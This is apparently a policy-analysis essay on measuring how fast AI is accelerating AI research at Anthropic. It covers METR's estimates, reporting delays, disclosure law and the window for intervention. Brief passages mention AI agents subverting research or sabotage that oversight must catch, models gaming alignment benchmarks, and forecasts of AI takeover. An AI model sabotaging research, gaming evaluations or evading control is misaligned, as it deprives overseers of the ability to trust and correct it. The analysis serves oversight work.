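The main estimate means that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. Chan and Huamani quote METR's comparison, in which the company's benchmark gains over the past year matched those of the two years from October 2023. The range of 1.1 to 2.9, whose low end would mean almost no acceleration, matters more than the statistical interval, because the interval assumes that METR chose the right model for the data.

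METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster by comparison and mean that the true acceleration is below 1.9. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the comparison across companies would be misleading instead.

METR applies its conclusion only to well-specified tasks, such as those a program or language model can grade. It's uncertain how far the result extends to work with vaguer goals, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Some members of its team also disagreed about the result.

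METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

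Readers can examine the change in slope themselves, but they have to trust METR on most of the evidence about what caused it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

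METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

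In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had no access to the unredacted evidence, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

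### An echo of 2024?

A public capability index had accelerated sharply before the change at Anthropic. Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This coincided with the first reasoning models, which companies train with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were still too weak to be a likely cause.

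nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Its models sped up so much that they became the industry's frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. In this account, each company has sped up once, and the industry as a whole has not sped up twice. The acceleration that METR found might therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later at Anthropic.

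This explanation is fairly strong. It accounts for the similar size of the two changes, and it fits the absence of a second break at OpenAI, which also relies heavily on coding agents. It is partly compatible with METR's view of late 2025, but the two accounts differ over 2026, when METR thinks AI became the main cause.

If AI contributed little to the acceleration in autumn 2025 and 80% of it a year later, while the index kept rising along a roughly straight line, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, since a new training method often yields its easiest gains first, and METR may also have seen direct evidence of this in the redacted material. For an outside reader, the estimate that progress roughly doubled is still much better supported than the estimate that AI caused four-fifths of the increase.

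If reinforcement learning was the main cause of the acceleration, progress should stay at its new pace or slow as the easy gains run out. If AI's help is the main cause and keeps growing, progress should speed up again.

The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. METR's internal data are evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is 1.63 times instead of 1.9, and most of it began in spring 2026 instead of the previous October.

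Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% on other grounds. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

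If effective labour and research compute both double, software progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that proportion to METR's 80% would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still indirectly responsible for that compute. The distinction between labour and compute matters to a regulator, who could restrict research compute more easily than researchers' use of AI.

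### Thirteen months, or two years of progress

METR's report came about 13 months after the estimated start of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic's models made as much progress in those 13 months as they would have made in about 25 months at the earlier pace. The interval around METR's estimate puts that figure between about 20 and 37 months.

| Stage | Time taken | Progress at the earlier rate |
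|---|---|---|
| From October 2025 until METR's team began work | 10 months | 20 months |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months |
| From the end of the assessment to publication | 1 week | Less than half a month |

Most of the delay came before METR started its assessment. Working faster would have saved a few weeks, while starting in April, when Mythos Preview appeared, could have saved four months. But METR would then have had fewer models to work with, so its estimate would have been less certain.

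The figure of 13 months depends on a start date that analysts could identify only in retrospect. If reinforcement learning caused the first part of the acceleration, AI-driven progress began in 2026 and the delay in detecting it was shorter. On dprkay's reading, the delay from the Mythos jump was about seven months. Anthropic knew more than the public did. Its private August report, with data up to mid-July, already had a central estimate close to 2, about nine and a half months after the acceleration began.

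The early-warning threshold gives a second measure of the delay, one that does not depend on when the acceleration started. If METR is right that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, the public learned of this 16 weeks later. At the faster pace, 16 weeks brings about as much progress as seven months did at the earlier rate. During this period, in August, Anthropic reported that research was not yet going twice as fast.

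### The earlier signs

The first signs appeared at the start of the acceleration. In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. Heavy users among its staff reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. Posts in *wunan's Shortform* argue that the card contained very little evidence against an imminent dramatic acceleration. They also show why few people expected one. One participant in the discussion did not believe the reported gains because METR's trial with developers had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

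Time horizons were growing faster as well. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of figures from the suite METR updated in January 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is a doubling roughly every 3.6 months, whereas METR had earlier estimated seven months. But the author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly and could not keep doing so once it made up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

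METR's test of Mythos Preview in March suggested another large advance, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the pace of progress had changed. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% interval for the model's time horizon as 8.5 to 55 hours. That range falls entirely within the interval for Opus 4.6, which was 5.3 to 66 hours.

Revenue also suggested acceleration. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

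The evidence from inside Anthropic had similar problems. Greenblatt thought the fourfold gain that staff reported in March was much too high. According to Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Kwa's July estimate of researchers' productivity relied on these figures, so it was sound only if the extra code was as useful as the old.

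Each of these doubts was reasonable, but together they may have led people to dismiss too much of the evidence. Suppose an observer in early 2026 gave a 10% chance that progress had doubled in speed, and then saw five signs, each twice as likely to appear if progress had doubled in speed as if it had not. One sign would raise the probability to 18%, and all five would raise it to 78% if they were independent.

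The real signs were not independent. Several came from Anthropic's own staff and models, so an error such as overenthusiasm about Claude could have affected more than one of them. But the reasons for doubting them differed: an overconfident survey response does not make time horizons grow faster, and a shift in revenue towards Anthropic does not raise a benchmark score. By July, an observer who considered the signs together had reason to take a doubling seriously, but not to be confident of one.

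Few experts foresaw the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

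## Who can see the indicators, and how soon?

By the middle of July 2026, Anthropic had internal figures indicating that its research had sped up by close to a factor of two. METR's evaluators read them during an assessment that began in August, and the public learned of them in November. How early a measure gives warning therefore depends on who is reading it. The reporting delay, which is the time between a change inside a company and the day a particular reader can learn of it, is part of the response delay.

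### From company staff to the public

Publication dates from the second half of 2026 show how long the public waited for different kinds of information about Anthropic.

| What the public learned | Period it describes | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own risk assessment | Up to 15 July | 14 August | 4 weeks |
| Share of work that Claude leads | August | 17 September | 2 to 7 weeks |
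| Division of computing power | 13 to 20 July | 17 September | 8 weeks |
| METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold | 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |

Outside checking took longest. The same was true in the spring, when METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May.

The delay also depends on the interval between reports. If reports come out every T months with data that are p months old, readers learn of a change between p and p + T months after it happens, or p + T/2 months on average. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August, so T was about 6, and p was about 1 for the August report. On that schedule, the public learns of a change four months after it happens on average, and seven months at worst. Quarterly reports would cut the average to two and a half months. If progress were twice as fast as before,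 the month and a half saved would equal three months of progress at the old rate. The documents that accompany new models fill some of the gaps between reports, but only when a company releases a model.

Evaluators see more than the public does, and they see it sooner. The February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about specific parts of the report. Someone with only the public version could not have asked most of those questions.

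Governments have no fixed place in this order. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop who had worked in government spoke well of the companies' willingness to share information informally, so some officials may hear of a change before METR does. Whether they do depends on the company's goodwill and on whom it chooses to tell. In March 2025, METR urged the US government to measure for itself how far the leading American developers had automated their research.

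### Models that only insiders use

Outsiders can run benchmarks on released models without anyone's permission, but companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. If the delay between internal use and release is constant, public scores show an acceleration late but at its true size, whereas a growing delay can hide most of it.

Suppose a company's best internal model has been gaining 10 index points a year, and the company releases each model two months after starting to use it. On 1 January the internal pace doubles to 20 points a year, and over the year the company gradually lengthens the gap to six months. At the end of December, the best public model is the one the company was using at the end of June. The best public score has risen by 11.7 points over the year, barely more than the usual 10, while the best internal score has risen by 20. If the gap had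 stayed at two months, the best public score would have risen by 18.3.

The error can also overstate progress. A company that shortens the gap from six months to two, with no change in its research, would appear to gain 13.3 points in a year instead of 10.

The gap between a model's first internal use and its release could plausibly widen, because a company has more reason to keep its best model to itself as research automation contributes more to its competitive advantage. Toner and colleagues therefore list the gap as a separate indicator that would be easy to collect. If companies disclosed when they first used each model for research, analysts could plot its scores against that date instead of the release date. They would still have to wait for the release, but the slope would be correct.

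The gap has not completely hidden an acceleration so far, since Anthropic's speed-up also shows in Epoch AI's public index. But people may still misread what they can see. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that automated research could speed up progress dramatically without most of the public or policymakers noticing, especially early on. It predicts that pundits will take the lack of visible drama as proof that the promises were empty.

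### What the workshop wanted to track

Toner and colleagues marked some of their proposed indicators as especially feasible to collect now, and some as especially valuable.

| | Marked as especially valuable | Not marked as especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible now** | Length of the tasks AI can complete; pace of research progress; impressions of AI researchers | Benchmarks for engineering; benchmarks for running experiments; gap between internal and released models |
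| **Not marked as feasible now** | Ability to do "messy" tasks; ability to learn new facts and skills on the fly; size and sophistication of the tasks staff delegate to AI | Benchmarks for ideas; benchmarks for strategy and leadership; research spending; employment; the kinds of task that research involves |

"Messy" tasks are those that have vague instructions, require a lot of context, involve other people or lack a clear measure of success. One way to measure the pace of research is to track how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance in training.

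Outsiders can collect only the first of the three feasible and valuable indicators without a company's help. Companies also have an advantage with the hardest benchmarks. A realistic test of whether AI can lead a research programme needs a training codebase, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies own the best examples of these, and models may already have seen the public ones in training. Even some leading indicators may therefore be visible only to people inside the companies.

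Toner and colleagues arrange the benchmarks as a ladder, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. Full automation requires AI to reach the top rung, but there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before it does. They suggest using the time AI takes to climb each of the lower rungs as a rough guide to the rest. This works only if the rungs are about equally far apart, and METR's results on judgement tasks suggest they may not be.

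Most information from inside companies comes from voluntary releases, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. Companies have little incentive to spend much on collecting it, and some of what they collect is commercially sensitive. They may also choose to release figures that support a story they want to tell investors.

Companies have since volunteered more than that description would suggest. In September 2026, Anthropic published its index of AI-led work, and OpenAI published figures on what its agents do. Both releases provide information about the size and sophistication of delegated tasks, which the workshop had thought valuable but had not marked as easy to collect. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, expects such releases to put pressure on competitors, because a company that stays silent may look as if it has something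 to hide. That pressure has less effect on timing and definitions. Each company still chose which weeks to describe and how to count, and neither has to publish the same figures again if they become embarrassing.

### In public or in confidence

The workshop did not settle on a recommendation. Most participants favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about whether it should be mandatory and how much should go to governments rather than the public. Toner and colleagues set out several options for the United States:

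- Officials can ask informally, invite testimony or set up voluntary partnerships, for example through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already works with companies.
- The government can require companies to report privately to it, under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act or under new ones.
- A two-tier system can combine detailed, sensitive reports to the government with more general ones to the public.
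- Legislators can protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Most existing protections concern illegal conduct, so an employee who reports something alarming but lawful may have none.

Mandatory reporting could reduce what officials learn. A company with a legal duty to report may let its lawyers decide what to share, and informal conversations with officials could stop. The law may also lock in a measure that soon becomes useless. If a rule written in January 2026 had required companies to report time horizons on METR's suite, by May they would have been reporting only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". This is a reason to let a regulator update the list of measures, and a weaker reason to oppose mandatory reporting itself.

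Chan and colleagues divide the work of tracking their 14 metrics among different actors. They suggest that companies start mostly with records they already have or could easily produce, such as headcount, computing power and lists of permissions. Third parties can estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, and build the surveys and time-tracking software that companies would need.

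They recommend that governments set up systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry totals. The four candidates for reporting they consider promising are AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI tried to subvert research, the division of computing power, and the capital share.

Test results are generally less sensitive. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish good benchmark scores for marketing and recruitment, though they may leave out weak ones. Comparisons between AI working alone and AI working with people are more awkward to publish. If the mixed teams do much better, the company's claims about its agents look inflated, and if AI does better alone, the public may worry about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. The overall rate at which oversight catches sabotage in tests is fairly safe to publish, but a breakdown by type of attack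 could show an attacker what works.

Industry totals protect companies' secrets less well when few companies report. If three report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. Totals can also hide acceleration at a single company. METR's estimate of acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and a regulator who saw only an industry-wide figure might have missed how fast one company was moving. Confidential reports from each company avoid this, but then the public has to trust the regulator to act on them.

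### What the law covers

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) describes the dilemma behind the law. Governments that respond too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting for evidence may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to generate that evidence. It lets companies design their own risk management, has them disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. The law covers companies' safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

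The European Union's main instrument is its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Toner and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither the Code nor SB 53 did much to reveal how far companies had automated their research. They also warned that the AI Act may not reach models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. If it doesn't, European regulators would have no power to ask an American company about a model it uses this way for research.

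Since then, New York and Illinois have adopted laws inspired by SB 53. But in November 2026 Ziosi still counted the full automation of AI research among the challenges California would need to respond to, along with making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports are a poor substitute for the missing indicators anyway, because a company whose research doubles in speed without an accident has no incident to report.

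A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would address the omission by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group published its framework in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

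Britain relies on persuasion. The AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, published its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026. It discusses what developers could do about the automation of their research and what evidence would help governments and the public track it. The institute worries that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safeguards. According to the primer, agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Evidence that people had stopped doing so would be more useful to a government than evidence of another rise in the share of AI-written code.

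British developers have no duty to supply such evidence to the AI Security Institute. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements, but that best practice could later inform formal standards. It also wrote that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If that is right, checks at release come too late for some of them.

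### Reasons to misreport

A company has reason to understate its automation if high figures could invite regulation or trigger its own safety commitments, and to overstate it if they could impress investors. Anthropic faced both pressures in autumn 2026, when it was due to list its shares about two weeks after METR's report appeared. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses the claims of acceleration alongside the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) also says Anthropic had an interest in projecting an acceleration, but argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already under way.

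In the best-documented discrepancy, the public statement made AI's effect look smaller than the private one did. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but its private report was less sure. A company trying to impress investors would have publicly left open the possibility that it had. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but it does mean that readers can't correct for bias by assuming that companies always exaggerate.

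Honest figures can also differ because raters define AI-led work differently. According to 吕, Anthropic concedes that the line between work AI collaborates on and work it leads is subjective, and that comparing companies would require common methods and outside verification. If AI clearly leads 26 of 100 tasks and another 20 are borderline, a strict rater would report 26% and a lenient one 46%.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. In the July week that Anthropic sampled, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety research. When Anthropic counted only research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Both figures are correct, so a company that wanted to look careful could quote the higher one.

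### Checking the figures

Another problem with Anthropic's index is that Claude rates Claude's work. An outside team with access to the records could check the ratings fairly cheaply by having people re-rate a random sample of 400 tasks. This would give an estimate of the share of tasks led by AI, accurate to about 4 percentage points either way. It would also show how often two raters disagree about the same task, which may be the larger source of error. But the records include staff messages, so the raters would have to work inside the company or under strict confidentiality.

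In September, Anthropic announced plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published measures. This could shorten the reporting delay considerably, because evaluators already inside don't have to negotiate access after someone suspects a change. In Anthropic's case, most of the delay came before METR's team began work.

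Common protocols are at an early stage. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes how developers could produce and share evidence on three subjects, with a separate method for each: incidents inside the company, including whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misbehaviour; whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm; and how much automation is accelerating capabilities. If several companies followed the same methods, their figures would at least be comparable.

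Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature, because an auditor needs a definite claim to check and companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the model to game them.

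The objection is weaker for research automation than for loss of control. "AI led 26% of the work in August" is a definite claim, and so is a share of computing power. METR found a miscounted survey answer in the February risk report, which shows that simple checks are useful even without a mature science behind them. Auditors could start by checking arithmetic while researchers work on the harder questions.

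The independence of evaluators is a more persistent problem. Salvaggio describes METR's November report as commissioned by Anthropic, and METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. METR accepts no payment for this work, so "commissioned" is misleading if it suggests a fee, but METR depends on companies for access. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, 12 were done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. People who could do such checks also move between outside organizations and AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

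None of these arrangements covers a company that refuses to take part. For companies outside American jurisdiction, Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Anthropic said that it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a commercial argument, since the way a company builds AI into its research can be an important advantage. It is also a safety argument, because if rapid automation is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it would increase the danger. People who want AI progress to slow down have the most reason to take that argument seriously.

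The argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for results. A rival would learn far more from a description of how a company doubled its research speed than from hearing that it had. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Some measures fall in between. A detailed breakdown of computing power by activity, for example, would show a competitor where a company thinks the next gains are.

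*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that transparency sometimes reduces security, and proposes that companies publish their policies instead of everything about their models. A policy would cover how the company decides to build larger models, discloses dangerous capabilities and limits the risks of internal use. The paper relies on much stronger whistleblower protection to assure outsiders that companies follow these policies. This would protect most trade secrets, but it would be better at revealing misconduct than at revealing the pace of automation, because an employee is more likely to report a broken promise than a gradual increase in the share of work that agents do.

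A proposal at the other extreme would abolish secrecy between developers. In *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to regulate advanced AI jointly. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that anything one AI researcher could see would be visible to all, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run any experiment that someone else could run. If one party disliked what another was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Rivals would learn each other's methods at once, so this much openness makes sense only if they have already agreed to limit how they use those methods.

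## How long is the window for intervention, and what shortens it?

Disclosure helps only if people can still act on what they learn. How long they have depends on the action, because a company can stop a training run in a day, while governments may need years to negotiate a treaty. For any one action,

usable window = closing date − signal date − response delay

The closing date is the last day on which the action could take effect and still change the outcome at an acceptable cost. The signal date is the day the first measurable change happens, not the day it is reported, because the response delay already includes measuring and reporting. If the result is four months, people can lose four months to argument or error and still act in time. A negative result means the action comes too late even with no time lost.

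When the window closes depends on what the intervention is meant to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several dates that people may mean when they discuss how much time is left, including when an AI system first has some ability, when AI runs AI research with humans functionally out of the loop, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A rule that people must approve major research decisions has to take effect while people still understand those decisions. Defences against AI-assisted hacking have to be ready before attackers get a model that is good at it, which may happen before or after people lose that understanding.

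### How long different actions take

Companies can act fastest. OpenAI shut down a compromised training service in July 2026 without waiting for anyone outside the company. Moving staff to safety research takes longer because they have to hand over their old projects and learn the new work before they produce anything.

Legislation usually takes a year or more. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024, and its sponsor introduced a narrower one, SB 53, in January 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

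International agreements take even longer. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a famous case of quick cooperation. British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The process from report to enforcement took 44 months, even though negotiators had been working on the problem before the discovery.

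### A delay of eleven and a half months

Suppose a regulator relies on a quarterly figure for some aspect of AI research. The response delay might consist of:

- 1.5 months, the average wait between a change and the end of the quarter in which it happens
- 1 month for the company to compile and report the figure
- 3 months for officials to decide what to do
- 6 months to implement the decision

The delay totals 11.5 months. In that time, a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2^(11.5/12), or 1.9, and one that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of 2^(11.5/4), or 7.3. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. If that continued, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 370 hours during the delay. A rule written for models that can finish a week's work would then first apply to models that can finish about two months' work.

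Monthly reporting would cut the total delay only to 10.5 months, during which the faster quantity would still grow sixfold. Agreeing on the action beforehand would help much more. Officials might then need two weeks to decide and a month to implement it. Even with quarterly figures, the delay would be 4 months, and the faster quantity would only double.

In an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra suggests a similar schedule, in which companies would publish their highest internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, instead of when they release a model. Cotra would also like to know the fraction of code changes that AI mostly wrote and also mostly reviewed, because people had little part in writing or reviewing those changes.

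The interview also discusses having a government agency collect such figures confidentially. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret them fast enough, or raise the alarm credibly enough, for the public and policymakers to respond in time. Confidential reporting could therefore speed up reporting but delay the decision.

### From 26% to 90%

The closing date is harder to estimate than the delay. Anthropic's index of AI-led work provides two points to extrapolate from: under 1% in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Take the first as 1%, and let p be the share and t the number of months after August. Two simple curves pass through both points:

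- a straight line, p = 26% + 4.2 percentage points × t
- a logistic curve, ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.05 + 0.59t

The logistic curve rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again near 100%, as the use of many new technologies has done. AI would lead 90% of the work after about 5.5 months on this curve, at the end of January 2027, compared with about 15 months on the straight line, in November 2027. If the February share was really 0.5%, the logistic curve would reach 90% in 4.6 months, while the straight-line estimate would hardly change.

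Neither result is a forecast, because any curve with two adjustable parameters can pass exactly through two points, so the fit is no evidence that the shape is right. A logistic curve that levels off at 60% fits just as well and never reaches 90%. The index can also jump, and part of any rise may come from newly added tasks. Anthropic adds that it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow development.

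The two curves let us combine both examples. Suppose, arbitrarily, that an action works only if it takes effect before AI leads 90% of Anthropic's research, and that the signal date is August 2026. The response delays in the table are rough assumptions guided by the cases above.

| Action | Response delay | Usable window on the straight line | Usable window on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
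| A company pauses a training run | 1 month | 14 months | 4.5 months |
| A company moves staff to safety research | 4 months | 11 months | 1.5 months |
| A regulator adds reporting rules under existing powers | 11.5 months | 3.5 months | −6 months |
| A legislature passes a new law | 24 months | −9 months | −18.5 months |
| Governments negotiate an international agreement | 44 months | −29 months | −38.5 months |

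Only the reporting rules would be in time on one curve and too late on the other. A company has time for its own measures on either curve, though not much on the logistic one. A law or treaty would come too late on both if work starts only when the signal appears, so its supporters would have to start earlier or find another way to keep the window open longer.

### Forecasts of full automation

Todd also extrapolates Anthropic's chart, in a post Mowshowitz quotes, and concludes that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *Plan A*, also gets a date in late 2027 from the chart.

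That date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. The update uses several methods to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

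| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress, with AI's "research taste" (its judgement about research) as the yardstick | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
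| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they accept that their modelling may contain errors.

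The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company. The 1.7 in the last row, for example, is the group's reading of METR's report. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. But the 80% is only METR's guess, as a Chinese news report on the forecast notes (新智元, *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来*, 2026). The predicted date is also sensitive to recent history, and moved later when the group also required its model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

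The group's forecasts changed a lot during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI were advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI very rapidly takes over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%.

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. One was that Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, leading him to cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon such a system would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

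The forecasts seemed to have settled by August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November was under 4%.

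If an official had begun work in August 2026 on a law that would take two years, and had taken Kokotajlo's date as the deadline, the law would have been due about four months early. By November, the expected date had moved to 2027, which would make the same law at least eight months late. Forecasts that move this far on one report can also move back, so planning as if 2027 were certain would be equally risky.

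Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it depends on events happening after 2027, or if it fails when they take longer. He also reports a forecast from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

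### What shortens the window

Faster progress brings the closing date nearer while the response delay stays the same, so the usable window shrinks by a larger proportion than the time until the closing date. If an action takes 4 months and has to take effect within 12, the usable window is 8 months. If progress doubles in speed, the 12 months become 6 and the usable window falls to 2 months, a loss of three-quarters.

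Chan and colleagues note that it already takes years to understand a new technology and work out a response. They also warn that rapid progress could push officials into hasty measures, such as restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. If a government then has to repeal a bad rule and write another, it goes through the same delay again.

Fast progress also shortens the useful life of the tests that measure it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, models now take months to saturate tests that were expected to challenge them for years.

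A separate problem is that fewer people understand the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, an October study by the company's own economists (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If that output doubled again and they read no faster, reading it would take the whole week.

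Anthropic's staff have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, which may preserve some understanding. But junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and many senior experts learned the details in junior jobs. When a regulator asks what changed in a training process and whether it matters, a company with fewer experts who know those details will take longer to answer, or may confidently give a wrong answer.

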